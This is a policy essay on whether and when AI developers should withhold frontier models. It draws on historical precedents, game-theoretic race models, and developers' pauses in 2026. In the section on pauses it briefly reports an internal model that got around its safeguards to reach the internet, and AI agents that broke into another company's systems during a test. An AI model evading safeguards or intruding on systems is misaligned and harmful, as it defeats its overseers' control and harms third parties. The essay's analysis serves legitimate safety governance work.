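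The export controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption, which may have helped the intelligence agencies in the early years, but the controls were hard to defend by 1999. Some of the damage outlasted them. In 2015 security researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak export-grade ciphers, which programmers had never removed.

Bernstein's case is an imperfect precedent for AI because people can read his code but can't read a file of weights. SAN reports that the law professor Alan Rozenshtein sees no reason to treat distributing weights as automatically protected speech, although research papers and readable code about a model have a stronger claim to protection. The company that sued over the June 2026 directive argued about what export law covers and didn't raise the First Amendment.

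### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text for several coherent paragraphs. The company published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that OpenAI was not sure it was right and that other researchers could rebuild the model. The company hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

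When OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI then published larger versions in May and August, and shared the full model with universities that studied its misuse.

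By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Several developers of similar models followed its example and held back their largest versions. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own copy and decided against publishing it after talking to OpenAI. But a few days after OpenAI's August update, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues published a full-size model, described in *OpenGPT-2*. The two students had no previous experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of computing time donated by Google. They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. They also reported that they had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers about technical details, without success.

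Voluntary restraint kept a model the size of the full GPT-2 from the public for about six months. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, other developers had already released larger models. Withholding GPT-2 could no longer prevent misuse, and OpenAI wrote that it was completing the planned stages partly as a test case for later developers.

The nine months produced some knowledge. Readers surveyed by Cornell researchers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version half its size. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another team showed that extremists could train the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the model's text, but most of the articles it flagged could still be human work. If one article in 100 were machine-written and the detector wrongly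 flagged 5% of the human ones, about five in every six flagged articles would be human work. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The decision was reasonable in February, when the delay did little harm and nobody knew how people would use such a model. It became harder to justify as more copies appeared. Today the model is very easy to reproduce. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained a model of similar ability in three hours for about $73. It puts the original cost at $43,000, nearly 600 times as much.

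Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on it in *GPT-2 five years later* (Clark, 2024). He now thinks it is dangerous to base policy on a confident forecast. In a passage quoted in *3rd June 2024* (Willison, 2024), he compares the forecaster to an investor who is right about what will happen but wrong about when. In the extract posted as *GPT2 five years on*, he also warns that "Policy is a ratchet", meaning that governments almost never give up powers once they have them.

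His warning about forecasts fits GPT-2 well. The ratchet fits the history less well, because American officials loosened both the recombinant DNA guidelines and the encryption controls. The NIH loosened its guidelines within a few years because the evidence had changed, but officials loosened the encryption controls only after a lawsuit and long pressure from companies. A regulator is probably quicker to drop rules that it has to justify to people who can test them.

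### The five decisions compared

The table gives judgments on whether each restriction was correct, timely, collective and effective. The judgments on correctness are the most open to dispute.

| Decision | Correct | Timely | Collective | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing recombinant DNA work, 1974–75 | Yes | Yes | No, mostly biologists | Yes |
| Withholding H5N1 details, 2011–12 | Disputed | Late, since the experiments were finished | No, an expert board meeting in private | For a few months, while the journals waited |
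| Scientists' declaration against heritable editing, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Partly, since some countries also had laws | No, He ignored it within three years |
| Encryption export controls, 1990s | Doubtful, and more so each year | No, officials kept them too long | Partly, an elected government without court review | Only in part |
| Withholding the full GPT-2, 2019 | Reasonable at first | Yes | No, one company that consulted others | For about six months |

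None of these decisions was clearly collective. Expert groups were sometimes right without the public, as in 1974, but they also chose which questions to ask. A modest improvement for AI would be to have someone other than the developer choose the early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" for this purpose. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Neither OpenAI, which chose its own partners for GPT-2, nor the White House, which vetted the customers for GPT-5.6 in June 2026, was neutral.

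This table can't give a reliable success rate, because the five cases were chosen for being well known and having different outcomes. A technology that its inventor quietly abandoned would also leave little trace for historians. Even a random sample of five would be too small. If three of the five had succeeded, the true success rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The cases are more useful for showing how restraint lasted or failed.

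### Which of these conditions AI shares

Restraint was easiest when few people could break it. This is still roughly true at the frontier of AI, because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, but others soon catch up with any particular model. Students reproduced GPT-2, a leading company's best work, within six months, and Chinese models now trail American ones by about seven months. A pact among the leading developers could plausibly hold for months, as the pause on recombinant DNA did, but probably not for years.

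Earlier decisions also went better when outsiders could see what was going on. Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a fertility clinic's freezer, so the training of frontier models is fairly visible, but what a company does with a finished model on its own premises is not. He Jiankui's case suggests that visibility is useless unless someone has a duty to act on what they see. An AI company employee who learns of a reckless plan needs to be able to call an official with the power to stop it.

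AI differs most from the biology of 1974 in commercial pressure. Asilomar's participants worked mainly at universities, and Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first big company to use recombinant DNA, until 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once companies dominated a field. Companies already dominate frontier AI. The encryption controls suggest that an industry that loses sales to a restriction will keep fighting it, whether or not the restriction is wise.

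How fast a technology spreads depends partly on its developer. Readers of Fouchier's paper still needed a high-security laboratory, live virus and considerable skill to use it, but anyone with a suitable computer can run a model once they have downloaded its weights. A developer can slow the spread by keeping the weights private and offering access through a hosted service, but only until the weights leak or a competitor publishes a similar model.

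The NIH could also withdraw a laboratory's funding, a power no American agency has over AI developers. Universities followed its guidelines partly for that reason, but the guidelines did not legally bind private companies. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers. But they depend on specialised chips and rented computing power, so a government that wanted similar leverage would have to seek it by controlling access to those.

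## Should a careful developer release because a less careful one will?

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months, and two students published a copy after six. A developer that expects others to release a similar system soon may wonder what it gains by waiting. Anthropic faced this question in the summer of 2022, when it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei worried that releasing it would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he kept it for internal testing. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei still suspects he was right, though he told TIME it was "not totally clear-cut".

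The argument for releasing in such a case has four premises:

1. Another developer will release an equivalent model whatever we do.
2. It will do so soon.
3. Its safeguards will be worse than ours.
4. Releasing our model first will reduce the harm.

### Doubts about each premise

A developer that releases a model because it expects a rival to release one may have a rival that is making the same forecast. If five companies each release a model because they expect the others to, all five forecasts come true, even if none of the companies would have released otherwise. A developer also profits from believing that a rival will release, so it should be able to name the rival and show that the rival has a comparable model and intends to release it. Showing only that the rival has the model is not enough, because the rival may decide not to release it, as Connor Leahy did after rebuilding GPT-2.

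Even a correct forecast that another developer will release early may be a poor reason to release first. In the Larch case, a foreign developer published its model after four weeks, when the pump makers had repaired 16 of the 40 flaws. If Larch had foreseen this and opened its own model to everyone on the first day, attackers could have used all 40 flaws instead of the remaining 24. The forecast would have been a reason to help the pump makers work faster.

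The premise that the careful developer has better safeguards is doubtful, because rival developers each make this claim about themselves. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified moving fast by presenting their own companies as the safer or more trustworthy choice. At most one of these companies can be the safest. Hurrying also reduces any advantage in safety, because safeguards take time to build and test. A careful developer that releases two months early to beat a careless one may end up with safeguards that are no better.

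The last premise needs an explanation of how going first would help. A safer model might draw honest customers away from the rival's, but a criminal will choose whichever model refuses least, and can switch to the rival's when it appears. An early release may also make rivals hurry, as ChatGPT's did. Defenders benefit from early access, but a developer can give it to them without opening the model to everyone. The premise is most plausible for a system so powerful that its owner could stop anyone else from launching another.

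Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies on a different mechanism, which he calls a race to the top. A company adopts responsible practices, and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that a leading company does more to improve other companies' practices but also speeds up the field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this makes competitors race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei also says the method still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, so the method is a weaker reason to be first.

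Some people would reject the conclusion even if every premise were true. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job working on them. If he declines, a more zealous chemist will take his place. On an outcome-based view, George should take the job and work slowly. Williams thought this view overlooked people's special responsibility for their own actions. A developer could refuse to release a dangerous model for the same reason, though this would not help people whom its model, being safer than a rival's, would have protected. For most developers, the dispute is about whether the premises are true, and economists and philosophers have modeled races to find out when they would be.

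### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how much safety competing teams would give up to be first. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

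A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and μ is 2, so the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as dropping all precautions. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety. A team that reduced its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about five percentage points. But it would also add a 10% risk of disaster to the half of cases it would have won anyway, which is a five-point loss that cancels the gain.

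Suppose both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader can no longer be sure of winning with full precautions, because the runner-up could overtake it by taking fewer. It reduces its safety until the runner-up would rather lose than take the risk needed to win. At that point, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. Here that is 0.3/1, or 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that was ahead by 1 or more could keep complete safety. Over all possible leads, the risk averages 42%.

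The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, more teams, more enmity and more knowledge all raise the risk. Ignorance is safest throughout the model, but private knowledge is not always safer than public knowledge. For example, taking risks counts for more than skill when μ and enmity are both 0.5. The chance of disaster with two teams is then 78% if each knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's.

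The teams in this model race only once. Losing is less serious for companies that sell ordinary AI systems, since the leader changes every few weeks and a company that falls behind can try again. The model fits best when developers think that whoever builds the next system will stay ahead for good. The teams in the model also cannot make agreements with each other, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements, joint projects and mergers as ways to escape the race.

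### When a shared disaster drops out of the comparison

Tan, a finance researcher, argues that a worse potential disaster may not make developers more careful. He models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human mental work. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize if the system is safe, and both suffer if it isn't.

Suppose the prize is worth W = 1, a disaster means a loss of D = 100 for each rival, and the risk of disaster is q = 5%. Going first has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, so a developer with no competitors would withhold the system. But if its rival will certainly release a system with the same risk, waiting has an expected value of −0.05 × 100 = −5, which is 0.95 worse than going first.

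If the disaster were ten times as bad, going first would be worth −49.05 and waiting −50. The difference would still be 0.95, because the expected loss from disaster is the same either way. Tan's "suicide region" is the set of situations in which rivals deploy even though each expects to lose by it. A worse disaster enlarges this region because it makes more deployments unprofitable without reducing anyone's incentive to go first.

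If deploying costs 0.19, a developer that is sure its rival will deploy will do so too for any prize above 0.2. But deployment is worthwhile for the developer only if the prize is above about 5.5, and for the two rivals together only if it is above about 10.7, since both would suffer the disaster. The threshold for society would be higher still, because Tan counts only the two rivals' losses.

His result depends on the rival's release being certain. Suppose instead that the rival will hold back with probability a if the developer waits, and that nobody gains or loses anything if both hold back. Waiting is then worth −5 × (1 − a), and the gain from going first is

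−4.05 + 5 × (1 − a) = 0.95 − 5a.

Releasing first and waiting are equally good when a, the chance that the rival will hold back, is 19%. A developer that is 90% sure its rival will release should therefore go first, but one that is only 80% sure should wait. The size of the disaster, D, now matters a lot. If D is 1,000, a 1.9% chance that the rival will hold back is enough to make waiting better.

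A 19% chance that every rival holds back is harder to reach when there are more rivals. If four rivals decide independently, each must have about a 66% chance of holding back. This resembles the problem of well-meaning actors who misjudge a release, except that these rivals may have judged their own interests correctly.

Tan also assumes that one release ends the race. If the rival will release its model even after the developer goes first, with an independent 5% risk, the total risk from both releases is 9.75%. Going first is then worth 0.9025 − 9.75, or about −8.85, compared with −5 for waiting, so waiting is better even though the rival is certain to release.

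How much risk a second release adds depends on the kind of harm. It may add little if both models would give the same criminals the same ability. But if the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, each release adds a new chance of disaster.

### When one rival is more dangerous

Suppose the developer's own risk is still 5%, but its rival will certainly release a system with a risk of 10%. Waiting is then worth −10, so going first is better by 5.95. Tan calls 5 of that 5.95 the "saviour premium", which is the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference in risk. So if a developer believes it is safer than its rival, the worse it thinks a disaster would be, the more reason it has to release first. With these risks, the developer should wait only if the chance that its rival will hold back is above 59.5%.

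But if the rival's risk is 4%, waiting is worth −4 and going first −4.05, so the developer should wait even though its rival will certainly release. A difference of one percentage point in the rival's risk removes the advantage of going first, and no current test can measure the risk of catastrophe that precisely.

Developers that underestimate their own risk can start a race that accurate estimates would have prevented. Suppose release by either of two developers carries a 10% risk, but each believes its own risk is 5%. Each will release first unless it sees at least a 59.5% chance that the other will hold back. If both knew the true risks, each would wait if it saw at least a 9% chance of that. A developer that wants to justify release by pointing to a careless rival should therefore let someone outside the company compare their safeguards.

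### Whether restraint can last

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion than Tan. According to Tan, they find that cooperation can be stable when the harm from an unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of being first.

In the example with a disaster of 100, if each developer is sure that the other will hold back, releasing is worth −4.05 and waiting is worth 0, so neither wants to release. If each is sure that the other will release, both want to release. Both waiting and both releasing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game. If D were below 19, each developer would gain by releasing, whatever the other did.

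Tan replies that Abraham and her co-authors describe rivals who haven't yet started to race. In his model the race is under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate, which is equivalent to setting *a* to zero. The dispute is therefore about how rivals behave, which can't be settled with an equation, and a company that is already racing can still pause.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a different game, comparing players who always play safe with players who never do. Two safe players earn 59 points each on average. If no disaster follows, an unsafe player earns 121.6 against a safe one and 68 against another unsafe one. A safe player earns only 5.4 against an unsafe one.

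If the risk of disaster is below about 51.5%, the only stable outcome is for both players to take risks. If it is above about 92%, the only stable outcome is for both to play safe. Between those figures, either outcome is stable. These thresholds are much higher than 5% because in this game a disaster leaves the safe player unharmed and the reckless player loses only its winnings. The paper also reports that players who fell behind were drawn towards unsafe development, which suggests that restraint is most likely to fail when one side is losing.

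Governments may have more reason than companies to hold back, because they also have to consider the risk of war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes arguments by Katzke and Futerman and by Young that a race between states is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. A race could cause a great-power conflict or end in loss of control over AI, so winning may not be worth the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, Tan's assumption that the loser gets almost nothing is too pessimistic, and so is his conclusion.

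### What developers have promised and what they have done

Companies' written commitments now depend more on what their competitors do. Anthropic used to pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

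OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also had a clause about competitors, under which OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Both policies lower a rival's estimate of *a*, but OpenAI's clause applies only after somebody has released a dangerous model. If every company followed it, none would go first, and restraint could last. A rule like Anthropic's lets a company abandon restraint because it lacks a significant lead, which can contribute to a race before anyone has released anything. In a close contest, no company has such a lead, so the rule would permit all of them to continue.

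Their conduct has been more cautious than these texts suggest. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were about to launch their own models. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that he delayed the launch anyway. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. The delay was short, but Anthropic accepted it despite strong competition.

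The pauses of 2026 were longer. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around its safeguards to reach the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

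On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Scripps News. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* adds that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable.

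Critics doubt how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement. OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra within eight weeks of halting that model's predecessor.

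Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the pause, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the pause. If investors did welcome it, the pause is weaker evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but restraint would also harm a developer less than the argument for releasing first assumes.

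The longer delay to Mythos is better evidence that Anthropic gave something up. Amodei says that Anthropic probably lost a large part of its lead of several months by holding the model back from February to June. Tech Trenches accepts that this delay was more substantial than the six-week one that made headlines.

These cases also count against one of Tan's predictions. He expects that a "warning shot", a disaster well short of extinction, would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the incident as one of two reasons he now wants AI companies to slow down. So a much smaller shock than Tan has in mind changed what at least one leading developer asked for and then did. Tan could fairly answer that both companies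 are still racing.

A developer that assumes its competitors will never show restraint is ignoring this evidence. But most of the pauses lasted weeks or a few months, and companies began several of them because of faults in their own models. These pauses are weak evidence that, if a competitor held back a model, a company would also hold back one it considered safe enough to release. They are even weaker evidence of what a Chinese developer or a company that has never paused would do.

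### Changing what rivals expect of each other

A developer could make its restraint more believable by agreeing to forfeit something if it broke its word. Tan proposes that developers deposit money before deployment, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond. In his equations, the developer loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe. With a 5% risk and a rival that is certain to release, the deposit would have to be worth 19 times the prize to remove the advantage of going first. To make developers as cautious as society would want, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, which Tan admits nobody could pay.

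His description of the deposit is more practical than his equations. In the text, a developer forfeits the money whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. Because this loss is certain, a deposit of 0.95 would be enough in the example. The scheme depends on a certifier who is competent and hard to bribe, and it does not restrain a foreign rival that has made no deposit.

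Sharing the prize reduces the reward for being first. Under a windfall clause, companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits from AI. If the loser received 40% of the prize, the gain from going first against a rival that is certain to release would fall from 0.95 to 0.19. A 4% chance that the rival would hold back would then be enough to make waiting better. If both received half, there would be no reason to hurry. Profits are easy to divide, but a government that wants AI for its armed forces may have nothing comparable to share.

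Verification can help or harm, depending on what it reveals. Tan thinks that a leader that knows its rival is far behind can take its time, but that a rival that knows it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader likewise takes full precautions when its lead is large and few when it is small.

For verification, Amodei mainly proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access to a company, much like employees have. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, as supervisors do inside some banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. One of them could confirm that training really started in January, which would answer the complaint that outsiders can't see the pause.

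But evaluators also learn how fast a company is advancing. After reviewing Anthropic's data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier, according to WPXI. A competitor that reads this has a reason to hurry. Evaluators could reduce the problem by confirming that a company has kept its promises, or has stayed below an agreed limit, without publishing how close it is to that limit.

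On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and prove their safeguards adequate before crossing each limit. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that they also asked other leading developers to declare that they would rather never build superintelligence than let humanity lose control of its future. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI has chosen to publish more, and will publish its own results.

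OpenAI's plan doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements in reasoning. Without an agreement, publishing perplexity figures might speed up the race, since competitors would learn who was ahead.

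Amodei would rather use the law. His proposals would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop its successor. A law would bind domestic companies that refused to sign a pact. It would also avoid the risk that competitors violate antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to delay their products.

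Employees can also influence what companies expect of each other. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites. Signing doesn't oblige anyone to stop work, but OpenAI's staff forced Sam Altman's return in 2023 by threatening to leave. A company that wanted to break a pact would therefore have to consider whether its engineers would stay. If competitors know this, they have some reason to trust the company's promise.

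None of these measures applies to a developer in another country unless that country's government cooperates. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't let either side check whether the other is holding a model back. Amodei supports the talks but wants to keep American export controls on chips, because he thinks democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

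Policies to lengthen the leader's lead and to reduce enmity may work against each other. In the race model with public capabilities, a leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. If export controls lengthened the American lead from 0.3 to 0.45 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 60% to 45%. If enmity stayed at 0.5, safety would rise to 90%.

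## What can still be decided after a less careful actor has released

Pacts, deposits and export controls may all fail to stop a less careful developer from releasing a model as capable as one that a careful developer is still withholding. The careful developer and its government still have decisions to make, but their options depend on how the rival released its model.

### Hosted, published or stolen

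A developer can shut down a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But a foreign company doesn't have to obey an American order. The American government could ask the company's own government for help, forbid American cloud firms to host the model, or tell internet providers to block the service. Determined users can get around a block by connecting through another country. A shutdown also can't undo the help a model has already given someone planning an attack.

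Once a rival publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, offered hosted access at once, and published the weights eleven days later (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Until then, Moonshot or the Chinese government could still have kept the weights private. Afterwards, only hardware limited who could use them. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, so most users have to rent machines from a cloud company, which can refuse to serve them. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

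Once a developer learns that its model has been stolen, it can still close the security hole the thief used and warn people whom attackers could use the model against. Learning of the theft may take months if an intelligence agency steals the weights and keeps quiet. If the thief posts the weights online, the developer can demand that websites remove them, and respectable companies will avoid building on them, but private copies will survive. Police can arrest a thief in their own country but can't delete files in another.

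### How long the lead lasts

Withholding a model achieves more the longer competitors take to match it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model on its capabilities index and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test was generous, because an open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in as few as 5% of resampled sets of test scores. The lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score.

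*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at hacking. It compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models four months older. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks, including one that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months.

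| Measure | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The last row is an October 2026 result from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Z.ai had made a stronger claim for GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws. A developer that wants to know how much time it has should therefore not rely on a single test, especially one the rival chose.

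These lags are measured from a closed model's release, so they probably understate the lead of a developer that doesn't release its best model. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which also suggests that the true gap is larger.

In the earlier waiting example, the developer should release after 16 months, when safety work has cut the risk from 5% to 1%. If a comparable rival arrives after four months, the risk will have fallen only to about 3.4%, and after seven months, to 2.5%. A hosted competitor may arrive sooner, since the lead on Epoch AI's index changes hands about every seven weeks. After seven weeks, the risk would still be about 4.3%.

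Even a short wait can be worthwhile. The expected value is 5 if the model is released at once, 6.25 after four months, and 7.4 after 16 months. Waiting four months therefore gains about half as much as waiting the full 16.

Whether the developer should keep waiting after the rival's release depends on the kind of harm. Further delay protects few people from criminals who can already use the rival's model, but if the developer might lose control of its own model, month 16 is still the best release date.

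### Who is waiting for the model

That calculation treats the world as one group, but withholding a model delays some people more than others. An intelligence agency can steal weights or train a copy on another model's outputs, while a small hospital can do neither. Commey models this difference for a laboratory that already has a system useful to both attackers and defenders.

He distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who will look for a substitute if they can't get the system itself, from opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to find. Defenders include thousands of organisations and volunteer programmers. Defenders and sophisticated attackers each obtain an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant chance per unit of time. In his main example, these attackers take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43.

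With those rates, if the laboratory withholds the system, an attacker has a 61% chance of holding a substitute after one year and a defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the weights on the first day would raise both figures to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. In general, the gain from publication after time t is q × e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which a group finds substitutes and q is how useful the system is to that group. If the system is equally useful to both groups, publication gives more to the one that finds substitutes more slowly.

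The result can easily reverse. If defenders take eight months on average to find a substitute and attackers take five years, publication raises attackers' chance of having the capability after one year by 82 percentage points, and defenders' by 22. A system that is five times as useful for attack as for defence can also help attackers more, even if they would soon have found a substitute. Opportunistic attackers gain almost the full benefit of publication because they would otherwise have had little chance of finding a substitute.

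Commey then compares four policies: keeping the system under controlled access, giving selected defenders early access before publishing the weights, publishing at once with safeguards, and publishing with few safeguards. He assumes that skilled attackers can remove the safeguards but that the safeguards still discourage casual misuse. As attackers get faster at finding substitutes, publication becomes more attractive, and in some cases it becomes better than control above a threshold speed. More useful independent defenders can lower that threshold. But if casual misuse or irreversible harm is serious enough, control is better however fast skilled attackers find substitutes.

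In Commey's main example, early access for defenders comes out best, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. He also tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and publication with safeguards wins in 43.6% of them, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with few safeguards in 6.8%. He chose the assumptions to illustrate the mechanisms, so these percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access wins 32.3% of the time when he widens the range of assumptions and 7.7% when he narrows it.

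How often controlled access wins depends more on the level of casual misuse than on the speed of skilled attackers. It wins in 2.5% of cases when casual misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. It wins in 25.3% of cases when skilled attackers are slowest and in 12.9% when they are fastest. A developer that says "the Chinese army will have this anyway" has therefore left out ordinary criminals, who may matter more.

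The model fits a quiet theft better than a public release by a rival, because in the model attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. When Moonshot publishes weights, both groups can download them on the same day, so the advantage goes to whichever group can use them first. In an extension of the main example where groups need time to use published weights, immediate publication with safeguards is better than early access only if defenders are quicker than skilled attackers.

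### Early access for defenders

Giving defenders the system first helps only if they finish protecting something before attackers get it. Suppose defenders deploy a protection at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the developer publishes the weights after a time τ. Commey shows that the chance of defenders finishing first is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos for about two months, and Z.ai planned two weeks for GLM-5.3. The table applies the formula to windows of different lengths. The top row uses Commey's main example, and the other rows use an assumed average of four months for attackers to find a substitute, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of the lag.

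| Attackers' average time to a substitute | Defenders' average time to deploy | Two-week window | Four-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months | 4.8 months | 9% | 50% | 70% |
| 4 months | 4.8 months | 9% | 38% | 45% |
| 4 months | 2.4 months | 17% | 58% | 62% |

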